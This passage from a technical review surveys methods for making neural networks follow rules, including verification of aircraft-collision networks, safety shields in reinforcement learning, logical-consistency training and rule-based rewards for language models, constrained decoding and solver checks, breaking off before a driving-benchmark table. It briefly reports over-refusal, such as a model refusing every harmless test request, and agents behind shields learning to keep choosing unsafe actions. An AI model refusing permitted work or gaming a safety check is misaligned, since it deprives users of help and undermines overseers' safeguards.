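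They tested ten properties. The table shows six of them, with the total time for the networks on which the search finished.

| Situation and rule | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 |
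| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 8 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 |

The last failure was a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already suggested this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. The verifier had correctly found violations, but the rule was stricter than safety required. A proof that the rule holds would not have shown that it was too strict.

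Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could make its proofs wrong. Katz and colleagues monitored these errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a sound result. The proofs also assume the measured distance and angles are correct, so a faulty sensor can still lead to advice for the wrong situation.

Computing time also limits the method. For one starting point, proving that the advice stays the same took six seconds for input changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

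### From pixels to stop signs

A rule such as "if no pixel changes by more than 0.01, the answer stays the same" is easy to write because it needs only two inequalities per pixel. A rule about pedestrians would need a formula that is true for exactly those images that contain a pedestrian, whatever the person's size, clothing or position. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make this point about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They add that anyone who could write such a formula could use it as the detector, without machine learning.

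Their solution is to replace the formula with a second network. For a driving network f, a developer trains a "specification network" g to detect stop signs. The rule becomes "if g detects a stop sign, f must slow down". The verifier combines both networks into one set of equations and looks for an image in which g detects a stop sign but f doesn't slow down.

Xie and colleagues built this on Marabou, a verification program for neural networks, and ran 2,200 tests on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property required f to choose a certain class whenever g detected it. For the traffic signs, the program proved this for every network. For the digits, every test but one found an image that broke the property, and the remaining test reached the 30-minute limit. None of the networks satisfied the other two kinds of property, though no one had trained them to.

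The successful proofs concern very small systems. The traffic-sign images had 16 × 16 pixels, and the networks f and g each had three hidden layers, with 12 neurons per layer in f and five per layer in g. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution made the property easier to satisfy.

The proof also depends on g. If g and f both fail to detect the same stop sign, the rule holds for that image. If g never detected anything, every f would satisfy the rule. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. This makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

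A specification network can also exclude meaningless images from the search. When the verifier searched for digits that f classified with low confidence, it mostly found random noise. Xie and colleagues then added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which usually reproduces unfamiliar images poorly. When they limited the search to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the examples they show looked much more like digits.

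### Verifying the networks and the rules together

In systems like DeepProbLog, a compiled circuit turns the networks' outputs into a final probability. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) checks whether small changes to the pixels can alter that final result. The method attaches the circuit to the networks and passes intervals, instead of single numbers, through the whole calculation.

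Their driving example has two rules: brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and either brake or accelerate, never both. If r, c, b and a are the probabilities of "red light", "car in front", "brake" and "accelerate", the rules hold with probability

b + a(1 − r)(1 − c).

Suppose small changes to an image can move r between 0.5 and 0.7, c between 0.7 and 0.9, b between 0.6 and 0.8, and a between 0.2 and 0.4. Taking the worst end of each interval gives 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606. This is above 0.5, so the program certifies the image as robust. The true minimum is slightly higher, at 0.612, because a and b add up to 1, so a is 0.4 when b is 0.6. The interval method ignores this link, which can make its lower bound too low but never too high. It therefore never certifies an image wrongly, but it may fail to certify a robust one.

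Computing exact bounds can require checking every combination of interval ends, which means 2ⁿ combinations for n outputs. On sums of handwritten digits, a faster method that avoids this certified almost as many sums. With five digits and pixel changes of up to 0.001, it certified 76.7% of the sums, compared with 78.3% for a version with exact bounds for the circuit. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact version didn't finish any five-digit sums in 72 hours. The verifier Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

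Manginas and colleagues then tested two six-layer networks on dashcam frames of 240 × 320 pixels, far larger than the images Xie and colleagues used. The program took about 0.09 seconds per frame. It certified 96.8% of the frames for pixel changes of up to 0.00001, 82.6% for 0.0001, 6.2% for 0.0005 and none for 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The uncertified frames might still follow the rules under such changes, but the method couldn't prove it. Manginas and colleagues expect that it would certify frames for much larger changes if the networks were trained to be easier to verify.

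A frame can be certified even when a car is running a red light. If the light is red but the networks give "red light" a probability of 0.1, "car in front" 0.1 and "accelerate" 0.9, the formula gives a 0.83 probability that the rule is satisfied. The system then counts as robustly compliant even though it hasn't detected the light.

### Shields for agents that act

The methods described so far check one answer at a time, but an agent's actions also affect what happens next. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A shield is a separate component that blocks actions or changes their probabilities according to a safety rule.

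In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

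A program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. A state is "winning" if the controller can stay safe from there forever. The shield permits an action only if every state that could follow is winning. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent then never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to an unavoidable violation in the model.

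This construction exposes some conflicts between rules before anyone uses the system. For example, keeping the valve open for three seconds could make even an almost empty 5-litre tank overflow, and keeping it closed could let the tank run dry, so no state is winning and no shield exists.

The amount of computation a shield needs depends on the rule and the model of the environment, and the agent's network can be of any size. For a simulated car that had to drive around a block, computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, a shield with two rules about when a submarine may surface prevented all violations, but the agent scored no better than without it. The rules didn't cover the other objects that the submarine has to avoid or destroy.

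The shield has to stay on after training. When it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the agent may receive the reward for the safe action and so learn to keep choosing the unsafe one.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the environment stops behaving as the model assumes. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. The controller only has to be safe in environments that fit the model, so any departure from the model counts as a win for the controller in the game. This shield therefore permits every action once the level has risen faster than the model allows.

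### Shields that use probabilities

The original shield classifies each action as safe or unsafe, but a sensor may report only a probability, such as 0.8, that there is an obstacle. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) use such readings to compute the probability that each action is safe. If the sensor reports 0.8 and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, the probability that accelerating is safe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

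The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's probability of being safe, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, the policy might give "go" a probability of 0.7 and "stop" 0.3, when the two actions are safe with probabilities 0.2 and 0.95.

| Action | Policy | Safe | Product | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
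| Stop | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.67 |

The products add up to 0.425, which is the probability that the old policy chooses a safe action. For the new policy it is 0.33 × 0.2 + 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.70. Yang and colleagues prove that the reweighting never lowers this probability. But the agent in the example still chooses "go" a third of the time, and if both actions had a 0.2 probability of being safe, the shield would not change the policy. The proof also uses the shield's estimates of safety, which may be wrong.

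The agents trained on two versions of each of three simple games, using sensors that were over 99% accurate. The hard shield rounds every sensor reading to yes or no. The table shows rule violations during training, scaled separately for each game, and lower values are better.

| Game | No shield | Hard shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
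| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield did better overall, but probably not because it copes better with noise. With noisy sensors, a simple average over the six versions is 0.55 for the hard shield and 0.33 for the probabilistic one. With perfect sensors the averages were 0.58 and 0.34, so the gap was just as wide. Much of it seems to come from a semantic-loss penalty that Yang and colleagues added to the training objective. Without that penalty, the probabilistic shield averaged 0.49 with noisy sensors. Yang and colleagues also chose the penalty weight that gave the fewest violations for each version, which favours their method.

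In Car Racing, the shield's rules don't cover every way the car can end up on the grass, which it has to avoid. When there is grass on one side only, the shield forbids the car to accelerate or to turn towards the grass. No rule takes the car's speed into account, so a fast car can slide onto the grass after a series of permitted actions. The program also has a reading for grass ahead, but neither rule uses it. Even with perfect sensors, the hard shield led to more violations than no shield (0.84 against 0.60 on one track and 0.67 against 0.55 on the other). Yang and colleagues suggest that, to learn in this environment, agents have to take some actions that the shield classifies as unsafe.

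Looking further ahead reduces violations but quickly requires much more computation. In Pacman, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.65, and looking three steps ahead reduced them to 0.57. With four steps, the compiled circuit was over 3,000 times as large as with one, and evaluating it took 27 seconds.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends the method to options, which are courses of action that last several steps. It notes that specifying several future steps exactly in the logic program can be cumbersome. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) extends the original approach to safety rules that contain parameters, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) extends it to guarantees about the probability of staying safe.

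### The guarantees side by side

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as starting weights (KBANN) | The network reproduces the rules before training | Rules without cycles; nothing holds after training |
| Penalties | Nothing about new inputs; an input with a semantic loss close enough to zero gets an admissible answer | For that input, independent outputs and a cut-off of 0.5 |
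| Constraint layers | Every output satisfies every constraint | The constraints can all hold at once, and the layer stays in place |
| Layers for numerical limits | Every output stays within the limits | At least one admissible output exists for each input, and any solver returns an exact answer |
| Monotonic networks | The output never falls when a chosen input rises | Weights on the relevant paths are never negative, and activation functions never decrease |
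| Reasoning over concepts (DeepProbLog) | A label that contradicts the rules, given the predicted concepts, has probability zero | Exact reasoning; the concepts may still be wrong |
| Formal verification (Reluplex) | This trained network obeys the rule for every input in the stated range | Rounding errors don't matter, and the sensors report the true situation |
| Verification with a specification network | The network obeys the rule on every image in which the specification network detects the concept | The specification network detects the concept whenever it is present |
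| Robustness verification of networks and rules | No pixel change up to a stated size lowers the probability that the rules hold to 0.5 or less | Covers only the images checked, and relies on the networks' own reading of them |
| Original shield | No sequence of actions breaks the safety rule | The environment stays within the model, the shield's inputs are correct, and the shield stays on |
| Probabilistic shield | At each step, the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to choose a safe action, by the shield's own estimate | For real safety, the estimates must be accurate and the rules must cover the danger |

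## Rules in language models

A constraint layer or a shield works with a fixed list of outputs, such as "stop" and "go", but a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. Some rules concern form, such as requiring the output to be a valid computer program. Others concern content, such as forbidding a shop's chatbot to promise refunds the shop doesn't give, and a program can't check these without interpreting the text. Designers can apply rules during training, while the model writes, or once the text is complete.

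### Training for consistent answers

Llama 2 70B (2023) answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report this example in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* and use the semantic loss to train models, called LoCo-LMs, to avoid such contradictions. For each fact in a rule, a program asks the model a yes-or-no question and records the probability of "yes". These probabilities take the place of the outputs for "red" and "green" in the traffic-light example.

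A model could satisfy the rule "if it is a flower, it is mortal" just by giving "a daffodil is a flower" a low probability. Calanzone and colleagues therefore fix the "if" part to its known truth value. In this example, the rule is then satisfied only if the daffodil is both a flower and mortal. If the model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" 0.3, the probability of satisfying the rule is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and training raises the probabilities of both statements.

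The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and if-then rules. "Negation" is the share of statements for which the model gives opposite answers to the statement and its denial.

| Model and training | Facts | If-then rules | Negation | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023), no extra training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| The same, prompted to reason step by step | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
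| Llama 2 70B, no extra training | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 7B, trained on facts only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7B, trained on negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 7B, trained on if-then rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 7B, trained on both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

A model trained only on if-then rules followed them almost perfectly, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Training on both if-then and negation rules gave the best average score, well above that of a model ten times as large. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) improved similarly, from 0.52 to 0.78. The gains carried over less evenly to ConceptNet, another collection of facts, where the average rose from 0.53 to 0.65 but the score for reversed rules ("if it is not mortal, it is not a flower") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

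As with the penalties for image classifiers, the rules helped most when data were scarce. Macaw-Large (2021), a smaller model, reached a consistency of 0.82 without the rules and 0.92 with them when trained on 5% of the available facts. With 75% of the facts, it reached 0.98 either way. The training also reduced general fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2 for the 7B model trained on both kinds of rule. Calanzone and colleagues regard this increase as harmless, and 62.2 is far below the 116.9 that resulted from training on facts alone.

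LoCo-LMs covers yes-or-no answers to prepared questions. Free text has too many possible continuations to compute the probability of obeying a rule by summing over them all, so *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) approximates it in the neighbourhood of one text the model has written. The paper reports less toxic output from GPT-2 (2019). Like other penalties, neither method guarantees that the model will obey the rules.

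### Rewards computed from written rules

Companies also want language models to follow rules of conduct that no logical formula captures, such as "a refusal should not lecture the user". They usually teach conduct by reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a reward model trained on human ratings gives it a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI added a second score, computed from written rules.

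They first split the rules into simple yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true. The total reward is

R = R₀ + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R₀ is the reward model's score and the weights wᵢ come from a small fitting step. For that step, a program generates several answers to each request and ranks them by the written rules. Whenever answer a should rank above answer b, the fitting step reduces max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)).

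For example, suppose the reward model gives a judgmental refusal 2.0 and a polite one 1.5, so the wrong one scores higher. The grader puts the probability of "judgmental" at 0.9 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Adding this probability with a weight of −2 changes the totals to 0.2 and 1.4. The polite refusal now leads by more than 1, so the fitting loss for this pair drops from 1.5 to zero.

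Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a chat model about the size of GPT-4 (2023). One learned only from helpfulness ratings, one also learned from human safety ratings, and one learned from helpfulness ratings and the rules. For the first three columns, members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The last column uses an automatic check on unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

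| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 of the two | No disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 69.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.0% |

The paper's main result is an F1 score of 97.1 for the model trained with rules, against 91.7 for the one trained on human ratings. But F1 treats needless refusals and harmful answers as equally bad. On WildChat, the model trained with rules produced disallowed content in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the other model. Which model is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. The human ratings were also hard to get right. The first set contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the resulting model refused every harmless request in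 the test until the researchers fixed the data.

The approach needs far less human work, since people labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. However, it needs a capable grader. On those 518 answers, the largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly, and the next largest 74.8%. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. Training rewards whatever the grader approves, so the written rule affects the model only through the grader's interpretation.

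Later work looks for checks that are less open to interpretation. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) trains a model on logic problems and replaces the grader with a program that derives the correct answer from the stated rules. This removes the grader's errors, but only for problems already written in logical form. *Weather-R1* (2026) has a model reason about weather charts and rewards it when that reasoning supports its final answer. The reward weights are 0.1 for format, 0.3 for consistency and 0.6 for accuracy, so a correct answer that contradicts the reasoning before it earns 0.7 instead of 1. A language model, gpt-oss-20b (2025), judges which answer the reasoning supports.

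A model can also become consistent in an unwanted way. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that the rules it states match its behaviour. If its stated rule is to refuse a certain request but it complies, training can remove the contradiction by making it refuse or by making it state a laxer rule.

A language model that judges a text against several rules at once may also give an overall verdict that is inconsistent with its verdicts on the individual rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate consistent examples generalised poorly to new cases. It instead uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that compares the overall verdict with the judgments the model made on each rule separately before training.

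### Masking forbidden tokens

A program can enforce rules about the form of a language model's output while the model writes. The designer supplies a grammar, a formal description of all allowed strings. Before each token, the program finds the tokens that could still lead to an allowed string, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a program has to match the grammar with the model's vocabulary in advance, which can take a long time for complicated grammars.

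Constrained decoding is the text equivalent of a constraint layer. It guarantees that every finished output has the required form, whatever the model's weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the content is correct. For example, a report in the form "light: red; action: stop" can still name the wrong colour.

Masking also changes how often each allowed output appears. Suppose a model writes A first with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1. After A, it writes A with probability 0.1 and B with 0.9. After B, it always writes A. The rule forbids the string AB.

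| String | Model alone | With masking | Model restricted to allowed strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| AB | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The last column deletes AB and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.19, as a Semantic Probabilistic Layer would. Masking gives a very different result because it decides one token at a time. Both A and B can begin an allowed string, so the mask doesn't change the first choice, and 90% of outputs start with A. After A, the model would nearly always have written B, but the mask forces it to write A again. This makes AA nine times as common as BA, although the model originally gave AA a slightly lower probability.

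*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) shows the effect in a real model. Park, Wang and colleagues told Mixtral 8x7B (2023) to write a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, which it did about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended with a 1, because whenever the model began with 0, it had to continue to 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out that even a model that considered all 17 strings equally likely would produce 00000 half the time instead of once in 17.

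*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the masking in common tools such as XGrammar and Outlines samples from this distorted distribution. The distortion is small if the model nearly always produces the required format anyway. If the model in the first example obeyed the rule 99% of the time after writing A, the correct share of AA would be 89.9%, and masking would give 90%. The distortion is more serious when the rule excludes what the model was about to write, or when the variety of outputs matters. For example, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that when generated inputs were used to test a program, distorted samples reached fewer parts of its code.

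### Correcting the distortion

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, without the constraint, would then complete an allowed string. In the first example, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for B. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the correct probability of starting with A, 0.47. In a real model, calculating this chance would require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations.

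Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples. ASAp starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes at each step. After sampling AA, it has recorded that the mask removed 0.9 after the first A, so it lowers the estimate for A from 1 to 0.1. From then on, it samples with exactly the right probabilities in this small example. The first output still comes from plain masking, so the method doesn't help someone who wants a single answer.

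ASAp's estimates provably converge to the correct values, but convergence can be slow. In tests with Mistral 7B (2023), some tasks showed hardly any improvement after 2,000 samples. The effect on correctness also varied. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples out of 2,000 and masking produced 12, while on another ASAp produced 69 and masking 363. Samples that follow the model's distribution faithfully are only as good as the model, and a distortion can happen to favour the right answer. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer et al., 2025) accepts some remaining distortion in exchange for much less computation, and reports similar task results.

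Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, avoid repeated sampling by estimating the future with a simpler model. Their system, Ctrl-G, works in three steps:

1. It trains a hidden Markov model on text sampled from the language model. In this simpler model, each token depends only on a hidden state, and each hidden state only on the one before.
2. It turns the rule into a small machine that reads one token at a time. For "the text must contain 'gets cold'", the machine has three states: nothing found yet, "gets" just read, and phrase complete.
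3. Working backwards from the end of the text, it computes how likely the hidden Markov model is to satisfy the rule from each pair of states. While the language model writes, Ctrl-G multiplies each token's probability by this estimate.

An error in the estimate affects the style of the text, but the text still obeys the rule. If the hidden Markov model estimated the chance of obeying the rule after A at 0.15 instead of 0.1, AA would appear 57% of the time instead of 47%. AB would still never appear, because its estimate is exactly zero.

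Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a sentence has to end with "in the park". The masked output breaks off in the middle of an unrelated phrase and then adds the required words. Ctrl-G looks ahead, so its sentence leads up to them naturally.

Another experiment compared Tulu 2 7B (2023) using Ctrl-G with GPT-4 (2023), which received the rules only as instructions. Both had to continue stories or fill gaps in them, using given phrases or keeping to a given length. Ctrl-G's output followed the rules every time, while GPT-4's followed them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions. Raters who didn't know the rules scored GPT-4 slightly higher on continuations (4.40 against 4.08 out of 5) and Ctrl-G slightly higher on insertions (3.67 against 3.44). GPT-4 is now old, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model follows such instructions.

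The hidden Markov model is the main computational burden. For Tulu 2, it had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters, and was trained on 5 million text samples. It must be retrained for each new language model, but not for each new rule. The running time is proportional to nmh², where n is the number of tokens in the text, m is the number of transitions in the machine and h is the number of hidden states. Because h² is about a billion, complicated rules quickly become slow to apply. The method also needs the probability of every possible next token, which a customer of a commercial model may not be able to see.

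### Checking the content with a solver

Once a text is complete, a program can translate its claims into logic and pass them to a solver, which checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Amazon sells such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks, as part of its Bedrock Guardrails.

Suppose a shop's rule is that refunds for cancelled orders go only to the original means of payment, a rule from a test for customer-service agents. A customer who paid by card cancels an order, and the chatbot promises a gift voucher. The translation is "cancelled", "paid by card" and "refund by voucher". The solver tries two combinations:

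- If the rules, the facts and the claim can't all be true, the claim contradicts the rules. That is the result here.
- If the rules, the facts and the *opposite* of the claim can't all be true, the claim follows from the rules.

If both combinations are possible, the rules neither prove nor disprove the answer. These verdicts are as certain as a mathematical proof, but they apply only to the formulas. A language model usually translates the rules and the answer into formulas, and it can make mistakes in either.

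If the shop's policy adds "unless the customer asks for a voucher" and the translation drops this exception, the solver will correctly prove that an answer the policy allows violates the formula. If the chatbot also promises delivery by Friday and the translation leaves this out, the verdict "follows from the rules" covers only part of the answer. Even rare errors add up over a long policy. If a model translated each of 20 rules correctly with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, it would get the whole set right only 67% of the time.

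According to *interwhen* (2026), a translated policy needs to be sound, meaning that each check agrees with its rule on every input, and complete, meaning that every rule has a check. Instructions such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" have no exact translation. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates written instructions for AI agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. An automatic check rejects policies with invalid syntax or contradictory rules, and a separate check compares the policy's meaning with the original text. The automatic check can't catch a policy that consistently permits the wrong thing. Catching one depends on the comparison of meaning, which can also be wrong. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) proposes reward models for judging translations.

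Translation errors can outweigh the benefit of using a solver. *Logic-of-Thought* (2024) describes how SatLM, a system that passes translated problems to a solver, mistranslated "can" as "abilities" and lost the fact that an ape is an animal. The solver then reasoned correctly from wrong premises. Logic-of-Thought instead adds the derived logic to the original text, and a language model answers from both. It was more accurate than SatLM on ReClor, a test of logical reading. The language model may detect a bad translation, but its reasoning lacks the solver's certainty.

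Independent measurements of the whole process would be the best basis for judging a service like Amazon's. Mu and colleagues' grader offers a rough comparison for one part of the process, which is deciding whether a simple statement is true of a text. The grader was wrong about 6% of the time, even though the researchers had tuned its instructions on the same examples. It used a 2024 model for a different task, so its error rate can't be taken as that of a current translator. The result does show why the accuracy of the complete check should be reported separately from the solver's proof.

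Language models can also write the constraints that penalties and layers impose on other networks. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested this on 18 tasks. Even when a language model's formula matched the correct one, training with the semantic loss changed the average F1 score by at most 0.02. The gains were concentrated on heavily constrained tasks such as sudoku, where they reached 0.11 to 0.15.

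### What recent models still get wrong

Recent models still contradict themselves, though less often than Llama 2 did. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models a question and then logically equivalent versions of it, for example with a double negation or "if A then B" turned into "if not B then not A". GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (both 2026) each answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but were consistent across all versions of a question in only 86.6% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 60.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI's o4-mini (2025), a model trained to reason at length before it answers, was consistent in 96.9%.

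The older model's lead suggests that reasoning before answering removes much of the inconsistency without any added rules. Rewording a sentence in the passive voice caused little trouble, so most of the errors come from the logic rather than unfamiliar phrasing. Solver checks could run into similar errors, because a translator has to handle the same negations and conditionals.

Consistency training could therefore help at least the smaller and faster models of 2026, but this is uncertain because the largest gains of LoCo-LMs came from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that started from averages of 0.41 and 0.52. Masking is useful even for models that rarely make format errors, because a program that reads a model's output may fail on a single misplaced bracket. A model that gets the format right 99.9% of the time would still cause 1,000 failures in a million calls. Masking prevents these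 failures, with little downside for a model that already complies so often.

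## Measured effects where safety requirements were written down

Most of the experiments so far used digits, game maps or simple simulations. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) worked with real driving videos. They wrote down requirements that any sensible description of a street scene must satisfy, counted how often six video models broke them, and then tried to make the models comply.

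### 243 requirements for a street scene

The dataset has 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car. A model draws a box around each road user or traffic light and gives it labels from a list of 41, made up of 10 kinds of agent (such as "pedestrian"), 19 actions and 12 locations.

Of the 243 requirements, 214 forbid two labels from appearing together, such as "red" and "green". Another 27 are if-then rules, for example that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The remaining two require every box to have an agent label and every agent except a traffic light to have a location label. Together, the requirements allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations, or one in 441,000.

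These requirements cover only how the scene is described, not what the car should do. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out requirements that real pedestrians break, such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings". They also dropped every requirement that the human annotations violated, including the one that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, so the remaining requirements hold for all the labelled data.

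### What the 90% figure counts

More than 90% of the models' predictions broke at least one requirement. A prediction can do this by leaving out labels as well as by combining contradictory ones, such as red and green for the same light. A box with no labels breaks exactly two requirements, because it has neither an agent nor a location. A box labelled only "car" also breaks two, because a car needs a location and an action.

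Judging by the paper's other figures, missing labels seem to account for much of the 90%. Most predictions broke roughly two requirements. The share of predictions with a violation also rose with the cut-off for assigning a label, from just over 90% at a cut-off of 0.1 to 99% at 0.9. A higher cut-off can only remove labels, which can't create a forbidden pair, so the rise must come from the 29 requirements that demand a label. But the paper doesn't count missing labels and forbidden pairs separately, so their shares at any one cut-off are unknown.

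All six models produced real contradictions, reporting some lights as both red and green. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows one model labelling a light "red" in one frame and both "red" and "green" in the next. The paper gives the overall share of violations for the same six models as "at least 89%". The small discrepancy in this figure matters much less than what the violations are.

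### Risks that fall over time

The same paper has a medical example. A patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years can't be lower than the risk within five, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues selected participants aged 40 or over without diabetes from UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 people. They used 18 facts about each patient to train a separate model for each period from one to ten years.

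Logistic regression and random forests (averages of many decision trees) predicted a risk that fell at least once for about 20% of patients. Neural networks and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, did so for over 99%. The random forest was among the models with the fewest violations but was the least accurate at five years, so compliance again did not reliably indicate accuracy.

This measure is also coarse. Over ten periods, the risk can fall nine times, and if the probability of a fall were 40% each time, independently, 99% of patients would have at least one. A fall from 3.10% to 3.09% counts as much as one from 10% to 3%. The researchers say the direct harm in this example is probably limited.

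They tested only unconstrained models, but the rule is easy to guarantee. A network can output h, the chance of developing the disease in each year for someone still healthy at its start, and a program can compute the total risk r as

rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + (1 − rₙ₋₁)hₙ.

If h is 2%, 1% and 3% in the first three years, the total risk is 2%, 2.98% and 5.89%. The total can't fall because the added term is never negative, but the formula doesn't ensure that h is correct.

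### Penalties, corrections and both

To bring the ROAD-R models into line, Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three penalties, three corrections and three combinations of the two. The penalties use the fuzzy logics described earlier. For the corrections, a solver finds the cheapest set of label changes that satisfies all 243 requirements, which took about a thousandth of a second at most. The three versions differ in what a change costs:

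- Every change costs the same, so the solver makes as few as possible.
- Changing a label costs more if the model is usually good at that label.
- The cost also depends on how confident the model is in this particular case.

The score is mean average precision. For each label, the evaluation ranks all boxes by the model's confidence and measures how well the correct boxes rank above the wrong ones, then averages over the labels. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box reaches a set threshold. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size but shifted left by a fifth of its width has an overlap of 0.67, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75.

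The first table shows scores out of 100 at the 0.5 threshold. The combined versions use the correction that accounts for both kinds of information. In the last row, a lower average rank is better.

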